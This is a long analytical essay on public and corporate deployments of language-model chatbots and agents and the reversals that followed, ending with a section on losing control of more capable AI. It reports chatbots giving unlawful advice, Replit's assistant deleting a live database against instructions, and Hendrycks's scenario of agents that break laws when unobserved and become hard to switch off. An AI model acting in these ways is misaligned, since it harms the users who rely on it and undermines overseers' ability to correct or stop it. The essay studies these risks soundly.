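In October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams of New York announced a chatbot for people who run a business or want to start one. The city's technology office developed it with the Department of Small Business Services and outside contractors, using Microsoft's Azure AI service and partnership with OpenAI. According to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch, it was meant to spare owners from searching more than 2,000 city web pages. It was therefore an alternative to reading fixed text, not to an older bot.

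Adams promised it would give "accurate and correct information" because it drew only on the city's own material. But a model limited to approved documents can still miss the right passage or misuse it. When a reporter asked how much the project had cost, the city's chief technology officer, Matt Fraser, offered to follow up.

Five months after the launch, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested the chatbot. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024, includes these answers, two of which came from tests by a housing lawyer:

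| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not after the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
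| Is there any limit on rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

The answers also varied. One reporter was correctly told that landlords had to accept vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong answer. A city employee who tested that question once and got the right answer would have had no reason to look further.

New York City's chatbot was still giving unlawful advice the following week. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported answers stating that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten. The city could have punished a business owner for following its own chatbot's advice.

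Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but refused to take the chatbot down. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. His chief adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of the online map service MapQuest. The city made its warnings more prominent and told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

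### Nearly two years of repairs

Adams's defence is a version of the argument that early adopters learn from their mistakes. The city had plenty of time to learn, and in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to questions about city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology* (2025), published that December, shows how much progress the city had made.

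The city claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors objected that the city had left some questions out of the calculation. With every question included, the rate for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. These figures still rely on the city's own judgement of which answers were accurate. The city's August report recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors found one by asking about business waste twice. The chatbot first replied that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer.

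User feedback was just as hard to interpret. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors pointed out that 71% of ratings were negative, while the city said negative feedback made up about 2.25% of all responses. Both percentages seem to be based on the same 50 ratings. Neither is an error rate, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

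The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) says that the city improved some answers after the first reports but also seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. The auditors describe a city review in which the chatbot gave no answer to 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. It also failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed reply when the auditors changed the last words to "5 year old kid". Understanding loosely worded questions is supposed to be a language model's main advantage over a script. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording could particularly affect people who speak English as a second language.

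In January 2026, New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The Markup had found that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000, but could not determine the running costs. If people asked questions at the summer 2025 rate throughout the chatbot's 28 months, the foundations alone cost about $20 per question.

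By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and was directing visitors to its ordinary website. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested closing the chatbot to save money. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving was tiny compared with a $12 billion budget gap, but the chatbot was a useful example of the previous administration's waste.

### Social Security's phone bot

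The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, added a bot to its national phone line in April 2025. AARP, which represents older Americans, describes the bot as generative AI in *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. But an SSA spokesperson said that it only matches callers' words with frequently asked questions and "does not generate the final response", according to GovExec's *Senate Democrats want more information on SSA's use of AI* (2025). The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, also describes a bot that answers 74 frequently asked questions in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

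If the agency is right, this well-known "AI" deployment added speech recognition and stored answers to a phone menu and took over some calls from staff, but didn't replace rules with a language model. Its reported failures are also typical of a scripted bot. In one of about 25 test calls, AARP asked how to estimate a benefit. The bot recommended the agency's website, and when the caller repeated the question, it gave another stock reply, mostly about applying online. A lawyer in Philadelphia said that a client asked about a disability overpayment and got an answer about railway pensions, but the lawyer also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

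The agency had worked on such a bot under President Biden. Marcela Escobar-Alava, its chief information officer at the time, told KFF Health News that her team had wanted to clean up the policy data before releasing it, so that the bot's answers would be accurate and consistent (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*). In her view, the new administration released the bot first and planned to fix it later.

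*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) says that automation handled 40% of calls and that the average speed of answer fell from 28 minutes in fiscal year 2024 to 5.6 minutes in 2026. The inspector general had confirmed that the agency's 2025 phone figures were accurate, but also explained that they count anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September 2025 the official average was 7 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited just over an hour.

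The agency served 68 million callers in fiscal year 2025, up 65% on the year before. Employees answered 9.3 million of those calls directly and returned 23.8 million, which leaves about 35 million handled by automation. By the same calculation, the number of callers employees served fell from about 38 million in 2024 to 33 million in 2025, so automation accounted for all of the growth. The inspector general did not check the 2024 figures. Another 25 million calls in 2025 ended without any service.

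Waits became shorter partly because the agency put more people on the phones. The phone line lost 13% of its roughly 4,700 employees between October 2024 and June 2025. In July the agency began moving about 1,000 field office workers a day onto the phones, and the average speed of answer improved from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in one month.

None of these figures measure how often the bot is right. Among callers who answered a survey after speaking to an employee, 87% said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact, but callers who dealt only with the bot did not get that survey. The agency reviews transcripts of automated calls, so it could measure the error rate with little extra work. If about 10% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 400 transcripts would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

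### Robodebt and MiDAS

Fixed rules have caused far more documented harm in public services than any chatbot. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used the Robodebt scheme to find people it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the scheme often estimated this by dividing annual income from tax records by 26.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and would demand money back unless they could prove otherwise.

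In approving a settlement over the Robodebt scheme in 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and reported that government lawyers had warned about income averaging before the scheme began.

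Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system, in 2013. When the system found a discrepancy in a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could find fraud without human review, and the penalty was up to four times the disputed amount. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

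Both systems were deterministic and consistently wrong. Robodebt made the same mistake with everyone whose income was uneven, which is why it harmed so many people. But this consistency also made the mistake easier to prove. Anyone who knew the formula could show with one example that it was invalid, and the government could then search its records for every debt that depended on it and refund the money.

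A language model's mistakes are more scattered. If a model answers a question wrongly one time in ten, someone has to ask it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Finding one wrong answer also doesn't show who else received it. New York's chatbot page said that the city would generally delete users' data within 30 days, so it probably can't identify the landlords who read that they could refuse vouchers. The city could have kept the conversations, but someone would still have had to check each answer separately.

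This advantage of rules is smaller in practice than in theory. Robodebt continued for years after lawyers warned about it, because officials didn't act and many people who received a demand couldn't challenge it. The two systems did more damage than New York's chatbot largely because they could impose debts and penalties, while the chatbot could only give advice. A language model with the same powers and no human review could cause similar harm, and its victims would be harder to find.

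### Britain's slower trial

The UK government tested a chatbot before offering it to the general public. GOV.UK Chat uses a language model to answer questions using information from the government's main website, so, like New York's chatbot, it is an alternative to searching web pages. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, published the results of a first pilot in January 2024. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site where people expect the facts to be right. The model also made up some information.

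In November 2024 the team began a second trial, for up to 15,000 business users, instead of releasing the chatbot to everyone. New York's chatbot, which had a similar audience and design, had been public for more than a year by then. The main difference was that British officials looked for errors themselves and published what they found, while New York's officials praised their chatbot until journalists tested it.

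Caution also has a drawback, because people who can't find the right page go without an answer or act on a guess. But the fact that 70% of users found answers useful doesn't show that 70% of answers were accurate, because users can find a wrong answer useful. Landlords in New York, for example, might have found it useful to read the false claim that they could refuse vouchers.

Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city's chatbots did not use large language models and that staff closely curated their content.

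### Directives, staff cuts and contracts

Governments face some pressures that companies don't. According to the US Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security*, a 2025 White House memorandum requires each federal agency to publish a plan for complying with the memorandum's AI policy or state that it neither uses nor expects to use AI covered by the policy. The Social Security Administration also has a strategy for expanding its use of AI, which it wrote in response to the memorandum. This is close to what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive isomorphism, although the requirement doesn't force agencies to scrap rule-based systems.

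The page's title comes from a later order, issued in September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump has called anyone who doesn't use the new term "the enemy", but that some agencies still write "AI". A separate order directs agencies to bring major public services onto a single website, America.gov, according to *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence'* (Open Magazine, 2026).

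Social Security now says it has used super intelligence for more than 20 years, which must include software much older than today's language models. An agency can therefore satisfy some political demands by renaming software it already has. Official announcements, like those of companies that relabel their chatbots, probably overstate how many rule-based systems have been replaced.

Staff cuts put more direct pressure on an agency. Social Security went from about 57,000 employees to about 51,400 in 2025. When a member of Congress raised the low staffing level, the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, replied that it was "also at an all-time technological high". Once knowledgeable employees have gone, the alternative to a bot is a longer queue, and even a poor bot may be the better option. The agency began developing its bot before the cuts, but they may explain why it didn't wait for better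 data.

Organisations can also acquire AI indirectly when they replace ageing equipment. Social Security's old phone system could hold about 12,000 calls before callers got a busy message, while some queues on the new one hold up to 40,000. The agency had good reason to replace the old system, and the new platform included a question-and-answer bot. Software companies similarly bundle AI with products their customers already need, but this supplier's bot used stored answers.

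Public contracts can make it hard to see who is responsible for errors. New York's chatbot was part of MyCity, a project to put city services on one website. The comptroller found that the city had spent more than $100 million on MyCity through about 50 vendors and more than 120 agreements. A consultant had advised that buying an existing product would be faster and cheaper than building one, but the city couldn't produce a documented comparison of the two. AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, told the city council that the chatbot's financial details were unclear because the city's master agreement with Microsoft wasn't in the public record. Without the contract, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft promised any level of accuracy.

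### Which explanations the public cases support

New York's chatbot fits the view that organisations adopt language models to look modern. Mayor Eric Adams repeatedly described the city's AI plan as the "first of its kind" and contrasted New York with places that were "running away from AI". An information cascade, in which organisations copy their peers, is a poor explanation because the city was proud of being first. Competition for customers can't explain the chatbot either, because nobody can get a New York business licence from another city.

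The chatbot's closure fits the career view. Adams had publicly promised accurate answers and kept the chatbot after journalists showed that it gave wrong answers. Mamdani had made no such promise and could gain by blaming Adams. He would have had a political reason to end the project even if it had helped thousands of people, so the closure isn't good evidence that the errors outweighed the benefits.

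The Social Security case fits the sound-trade view better. Millions of callers were waiting a long time, many had simple questions, and every call the bot resolved left more time for the others. But the agency kept a rule-based design, so the case is better evidence for automation than for language models. The vendor view gets a little support from the phone platform and almost none from New York, where the available records don't show Microsoft pressing the city to buy.

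Error rates from before and after each change would make these judgements much firmer. New York could have given the same 400 questions to business owners using the old web pages and to others using the chatbot, then had lawyers grade each group's answers. A chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time might have been an improvement if owners misread the web pages 20% of the time, but if they misread them only 2% of the time, the city was paying for a less accurate service.

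## How often rules are replaced and how often the choice is reversed

New York closed its chatbot and sent people back to the city's web pages. It is unclear whether that is typical, because no one appears to have published a count of the organisations that have replaced fixed rules with a language model, or of how many later changed course. The available studies measure how widely organisations use AI, not how often it replaces rules, but they give some idea of how common outright replacement could be.

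### What adoption studies count

Large American companies must describe their business in annual filings, which by law must not be misleading. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each company from 1 to 5 based on the paragraphs about AI in its filings. A company scores 3 if AI is part of particular products or processes, 4 if it also expects financial results from AI in production, and 5 if AI is central to its strategy and operations. In 2025, 10% of companies scored 4 and 11% scored 5, up from a combined 5% in 2022. About two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies.

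These figures are low compared with chief executives' enthusiasm in surveys, but they don't show that replacing rules is rare. A bank that swapped its phone menu for a language model would probably score no more than 3 unless it told investors to expect savings. The scale also covers other kinds of AI, so a company could score 5 without using a language model.

Yu and colleagues report that in late April 2026, 19.8% of US businesses of all sizes had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to a Census Bureau survey. A month earlier, the figure for businesses with at least 250 employees was 35.3%. The overall figure was 10% in October 2025, but the Bureau then changed its question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in "any business function", so much of the apparent doubling may come from the new wording.

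Organisations that adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations, tend to use it more over time. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that the amount of text it produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had it in June 2025, the amount grew about fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total increase (3 of the 6 times the starting amount that were added).

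In OpenAI's study of its own product, employees mostly used it for writing, communicating and summarising information, which fixed rules seldom did before. The study also excludes organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Companies usually build customer chatbots that way, so the study leaves out most of the systems that could have replaced a script. Rapid growth in AI use is therefore compatible with very few rule-based systems being replaced.

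### What deployed agents replaced

Data on agents are more useful here. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot.

When asked why they had built the agent, 80% of respondents chose higher productivity and 72% chose saving human hours. The productivity option referred to working faster than "the previous human/automated system", so it is unclear from the answers whether the agent replaced people or software. In the interviews, most agents helped with work that people had been doing, such as obtaining insurers' approval for medical treatment or diagnosing faults in a website. Some replaced a combination of staff and older software, as one human resources agent did.

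Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or people. Of those, 83% preferred the agent. The percentages suggest that about 31 people answered the question, so the 83% would be only 10 people out of 12. They were also judging systems they had helped to build, which further weakens the result as support for the view that organisations are making a sound trade. Another 26% said that no real alternative existed, so their agents did new work rather than replacing anything.

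The study says more about how much freedom organisations give their agents. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person has to step in, and in 47% it takes at most four. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of work in advance. At one of these, the agent always looks up a patient's insurance cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, in an isolated copy of the software where mistakes could do no harm.

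Many teams also limit the damage an agent can do. Six let it read information but not change anything. Of the surveyed systems, 52% serve the organisation's own employees, who can spot errors more easily than customers can. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep control. If their sample is typical, most organisations are building hybrids, or tools for staff who check the output, rather than choosing between a script and an unrestricted model.

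The sample may not be typical, because the researchers recruited people through their own networks and at events for agent builders. Their main analysis also covers only systems still running, so it would leave out an agent that failed and was shut down in 2024. Headlines about AI, by contrast, over-represent failures.

### Why famous failures are a poor guide

Journalists are more likely to report on a chatbot that invents a policy than on one that correctly explains a refund, so published cases can overstate how often replacing rules with a language model fails. Suppose that 1,000 organisations make this change and 50 regret it. If journalists report 20 of the failures and 5 of the successes, 80% of the published cases will be failures, although the true failure rate is 5%.

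Adding vendors' case studies would not give the right answer either, because vendors publish success stories. Both collections also leave out unannounced reversals. A company that restores its old script after a bad month has little reason to publicise it, and its customers may not realise that the system has changed.

Researchers could avoid these problems by randomly sampling 300 organisations that had a scripted chatbot in 2022 and finding out what each uses now. If 20% had replaced the script with a language model, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points. Asking the same organisations again two years later would show how many had gone back to a script. Until someone does this, individual cases can show why an organisation changed course, but not how often this happens.

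### Salesforce puts fixed logic around its models

The best-documented change of course is by Salesforce, a vendor of software that companies use to manage their customers. Its Agentforce product lets them build AI agents. By October 2025 some 12,000 companies, about 8% of Salesforce's customers, were using Agentforce, according to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents*. Nancy Xu, a Salesforce vice-president, told Tech Brew that unpredictability was one of the biggest barriers to wider use. She said companies could easily get an agent to hold a sensible conversation, but it was no use to them at scale if it didn't check a customer's identity first.

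That month Salesforce announced Agent Script, a language for writing fixed steps into an agent. Winkelmeyer (2025), in *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script*, uses a weather forecast agent as an example. Without the script, a developer writes instructions in ordinary English, and the model decides which set of instructions applies to a customer's question. With the script, the developer can specify which program the agent calls, which stored details (such as the customer's city) it passes on, and which other tasks it may move to. The model still interprets the question and words the answer. Salesforce's software converts the script into a map of permitted steps before the agent runs.

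Two months later, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president for product marketing, said that confidence in the models had been higher a year earlier. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* attributes this to the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore some instructions. Agents also "drifted", losing track of their task when a user asked about something else.

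Salesforce denied that it was retreating. In *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules*, published on 27 December 2025, Parulekar wrote that adding fixed logic "isn't a step back for AI, it's a step forward". Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, defended the company more fully to Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He said that the company had always held that a language model was not sufficient alone, but had learned from customers that models reason less consistently as a process gets more complicated. In finance or health care, he said, "90% consistency is not okay". *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* also rejects the idea that Salesforce had given up on language models.

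The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Salesforce kept the models but stopped letting them make some decisions. It had announced Agent Script well before The Information's story, so the story did not prompt the change. But Thattai concedes the main point, that models were less dependable in long processes than customers needed. A company that had relied on a model to follow such a process, and then moved the process into a script, did reverse part of its choice.

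Salesforce's experience with its own agents shows why it did not simply return to rules. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes a support agent that was told broadly to be helpful and began recommending competitors' software to customers. Staff responded with the strict rule "Never mention another company's product," but the agent then could not help customers connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Staff finally replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remembering that it worked for Salesforce.

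Like scripted chatbots, the strict rule failed because its authors had not foreseen a common and legitimate question. The replacement covers more questions but gives the model more room to make mistakes. Salesforce says it found a good balance but gives no error rates for any of the three versions. It also calls the strict rule deterministic but doesn't explain whether software enforced the rule or whether it was only an instruction that the model might sometimes have ignored.

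The company had the opposite experience with an agent that quizzed its sales staff on new products. The agent sometimes kept asking about technical details that no seller would need, and adding controls fixed this. The two cases suggest that fixed logic works well for keeping a process on course and less well for deciding what an agent may talk about.

Salesforce's customers do not seem to have left because of the change. The company counted more than 18,500 organisations adopting Agentforce by the end of December 2025, and about 22,000 to 23,000 later, according to CX Today's *Salesforce Reframes AI Model Competition Around Enterprise Work and Agents*. The later figure is only about 15% of its customers, and the company may not have defined an adopter the same way each time. The figures also do not show how many of these customers previously had a scripted bot.

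Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who need a script at first but rely on it less as they prove themselves. By September 2026 it was loosening control over some agents while keeping it over others. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes seven ready-made agents. One handles back-office processes with fixed logic and records every action. Another, called Hunter, looks for sales and can pursue a goal for weeks, making its own plan and deciding when to ask a person for approval. Hunter was still in a pilot, and Rijo notes that Salesforce did not explain how companies would limit what it can do alone.

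### Reversals that brought back people

Several better-known reversals involved systems that took over work from staff.

| Company | What it did | How it changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, a Swedish payments company | Said in February 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents | Began recruiting people again in 2025, after its chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered quality |
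| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot | Withdrew the cuts the next month, after a union challenged them |
| McDonald's | Tested automated order-taking with IBM at more than 100 American drive-throughs | Decided in June 2024 to end the test |
| Taco Bell | Installed AI order-taking at more than 500 drive-throughs | Said in August 2025 that it was reconsidering where to use it |

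None of these companies is known to have replaced a working rule-based system, so the cases provide little evidence about why an organisation would. The companies also reversed course to different degrees. Klarna kept its assistant and added people for customers who wanted them. Commonwealth Bank reversed the job cuts, which does not mean it removed the bot. Only McDonald's ended its trial, which had begun in 2021, before today's language models were available.

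The cases show that companies can reverse a decision quickly when someone has the power to object. Commonwealth Bank's employees had a union that could dispute the bank's claim that their jobs were no longer needed. Customers who get a wrong answer about a refund rarely have an organisation to dispute it for them.

### Forecasts of cancelled projects

Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would scrap more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Critics of AI often cite this as evidence that companies are adopting AI too hastily. The deadline is still a year away, and there seems to be no public count of cancellations to show whether the forecast is on track.

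Growth in AI use since then does not prove the forecast wrong. If companies started 100 projects in 2025, cancelled 40 and then started 200 more, the number running would rise from 100 to 260 even if the forecast was right about the first 100. Salesforce quotes a seemingly contrary Gartner forecast that 40% of business applications will include AI agents for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The two forecasts could both be right, because a supplier can add an agent to an application whether or not any customer starts a project to use it.

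Even an accurate count of cancellations would be hard to interpret. A company that runs five cheap pilots and cancels four may be choosing well, which fits Tewari's argument for piloting early and committing late. A cancelled pilot usually leaves the old system running. Cancelling is damaging when the company has switched off its rules, and Gartner's figure doesn't separate these cases from cancelled pilots. The figure also needs to be compared with the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects.

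### What changes of course reveal about motives

If organisations switched because of an honest mistake, they should change course soon after discovering it. An eating disorders charity did so when it withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, within a day of seeing the chatbot's diet advice, and so did Salesforce when it rewrote its support agent's instructions. A company following a fashion might also reverse quickly, but only once the fashion had passed. AI was still highly fashionable when these changes happened, so error explains them better.

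Keeping a system despite its known errors can point to career motives, as it did in New York, but it is weaker evidence when nobody's reputation is so clearly at stake. Suppose a language model costs an organisation $20,000 a year more than its old script did, counting the losses from its errors, and rebuilding the script would cost $50,000. If managers expect a better model to remove the extra cost in two years, waiting will cost $40,000, so it makes sense to keep a system they know is worse. An outsider would see the same behaviour if the managers were protecting their careers or if the supplier had made it hard to leave.

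An organisation that had kept its script working could switch back immediately and avoid most of that loss. The number of organisations that return to rules depends partly on how many still can, so a low number would not show that the rest were satisfied with their language models.

The spread of hybrids is the strongest sign that organisations learn from errors. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams in fields as different as insurance, chemistry and software repair, and most had settled on fixed sequences of steps by November 2025. That was before The Information reported on Salesforce's loss of confidence, so the teams were not copying Salesforce in the way predicted by the model in which managers follow others to avoid blame. Many named reliability as their hardest problem, and fixed steps are a direct response to it.

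Imitation could still have contributed, since people who build agents attend the same events and read the same advice. There is some support here for the sound-trade view, because the earlier break-even calculation favoured keeping rules for the requests they handle well and using a model for the rest. But if that design was better all along, organisations that first replaced everything with a model made a mistake, and supporters of the view have to explain why those organisations did not test both designs before choosing.

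The Salesforce case supports the vendor view less than it might seem to. Salesforce let its customers add fixed logic but did not force them to. It was responding to buyers who wanted more control, and it had a commercial reason to do so, because most of its customers had not adopted Agentforce and many were worried about unpredictable agents. Microsoft's planned retirement of custom question answering is better evidence.

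## What follows for more capable and less controllable systems

When the chatbots in New York and at the eating disorders charity NEDA gave harmful advice, the people in charge could switch them off. Many researchers worry more about future AI systems that could act on their own, do far more damage and be harder to stop. The spread of chatbots seems to support an argument for that worry:

1. Organisations have accepted less predictable systems for reasons other than measured performance.
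2. Those reasons grow stronger as AI systems become more useful.
3. Therefore, organisations will deploy systems that they cannot adequately control.

Here, an organisation has adequate control of a system if it can notice when the system does something seriously wrong, and can stop it or undo the damage in time.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if more useful systems will be harder to control, and only if laws, financial losses and managers' caution won't grow fast enough to offset the pressure to adopt these systems.

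### Unpredictable systems and uncontrolled ones

Some organisations have accepted unpredictable systems without good evidence of how well they worked. NEDA says it didn't know that its chatbot, Tessa, could compose its own answers, and New York kept its chatbot for nearly two years after journalists exposed its errors. But nobody has counted such cases, and most of the agent builders whom Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents to a fixed sequence of steps.

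Even if few organisations are careless, those few could do enormous damage with more capable systems. Suppose 100 organisations can each deploy a dangerous system, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so carelessly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A company that deploys a chatbot carelessly mainly harms its own customers, so the care that the other 99 take still protects most people. That care would protect them much less if the careless organisation deployed a system that could break into computer networks anywhere.

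People can still control an unpredictable system. Nobody could predict Tessa's answers, but NEDA took the bot down within a day. Australia's Robodebt scheme was predictable, yet it ran for years despite lawyers' warnings. In both cases, control depended less on the technology than on whether someone with the power to stop the system was willing to act.

### Competition and the removal of oversight

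Some of the pressures grow stronger when a system is more useful. In Tenev's model, an employer can't credibly threaten to replace everyone who misuses a technology once thousands of people use it. Customers who depend heavily on a product are also less able to resist its supplier. But if a system is plainly better at its job, organisations have a good reason to adopt it, so imitation and career motives should explain less of its spread.

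Two papers argue that organisations would give up control even if they all measured performance correctly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to AI. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies want different systems, developers base new versions on old ones, and others copy successful designs.

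Hendrycks expects the systems with the fewest restrictions to spread fastest. An agent that will break the law when it won't be caught has more options than one that never will, so it will tend to do better. An agent deeply involved in a company's daily operations is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. Companies that refuse to hand decisions over to agents lose business to companies that hand them over.

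In this scenario, people check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years in which it needed no correction. In a hypothetical case, an agent that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions, and makes 100 decisions a week, has about a 59% chance of going a whole year without one. If the company then stops checking and gives the agent 10,000 decisions a week, it should expect about one serious mistake a week.

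Hendrycks concludes from AI's own move from rules to learning that competition for performance has eroded the properties that help keep AI safe. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The later program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. It became much stronger and could also master the board game Go, but people found its decisions harder to understand. Mistakes in chess are harmless, so although the example is good evidence that developers will give up transparency in such cases, it is weak evidence that a hospital would.

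Competition can also take a long time to eliminate careful companies. Suppose that companies with loose oversight have 10% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 5%. The loosely supervised companies will need about 47 years to reach half of the market. If they grow by 50% a year instead, they will need about six. Loose oversight spreads much faster if careful companies copy their rivals before losing to them.

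*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling or any one organisation making a terrible decision. It argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they can't function without people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People have influence through votes and boycotts, but also because their labour is needed. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human labour.

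Each organisation that replaces its staff with AI removes a little of this influence, and those that don't are at a disadvantage. Companies that grow rich this way can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop the process, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

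A union challenge led Commonwealth Bank to withdraw its job cuts, which is a small example of the influence workers could lose to automation. A bank that had already automated those jobs would have faced no such challenge. Replacing a phone menu with a language model takes no one's job, so we can learn little about this loss of influence from cases in which models replace rules. Cases in which they replace people are more relevant.

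The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may not hold, because if wages collapsed, AI companies might lose many of the customers and much of the political stability they need to keep investing.

### Slow adoption where errors are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, take a more optimistic view of organisations. They also consider electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, and progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. A language model is a method, for example, and a code editor that uses one is a product.

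Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulations change slowly. They also expect organisations to demand reliable performance on less important tasks before trusting a system with more important ones. If so, developers have a commercial reason to make their systems controllable, because they could not otherwise sell them for the most valuable work.

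Some organisations have limited their chatbots and agents because they were unreliable. Salesforce added fixed logic to its agents because their unpredictability was putting customers off, and the British government kept its chatbot in trials because the answers weren't accurate enough. But less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, New York launched a chatbot that answered questions about the law. Adoption is slow in fields such as aviation partly because a regulator has to approve new systems, and no regulator had to approve New York's. An organisation can also get an agent as part of its office software, without anyone deciding that the agent is safe for a particular job.

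The essay *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. This limited objection is sound, since the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual. A review in the online law journal Jotwell praises Narayanan and Kapoor's work but notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws about harm AI already does, such as misinformation and deepfakes. So a reader could accept their forecast and still favour stricter rules for today's chatbots.

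Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would also offer little protection from accidents at the companies that build AI, which test and use new models before their customers can.

### Errors that are large, hidden or permanent

A wrong answer about a refund is usually a small error that the customer can discover and the company can correct with a payment. An agent's errors can be much harder to fix. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. More capable agents could make mistakes that affect many more people, possibly without anyone noticing.

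The prospect of large losses should make organisations more careful, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an agent earns a company $1 million a year and has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year, so society would be better off if the company didn't use it. But if the company is worth $100 million, its own expected loss is only $200,000 a year, so it gains by using the agent.

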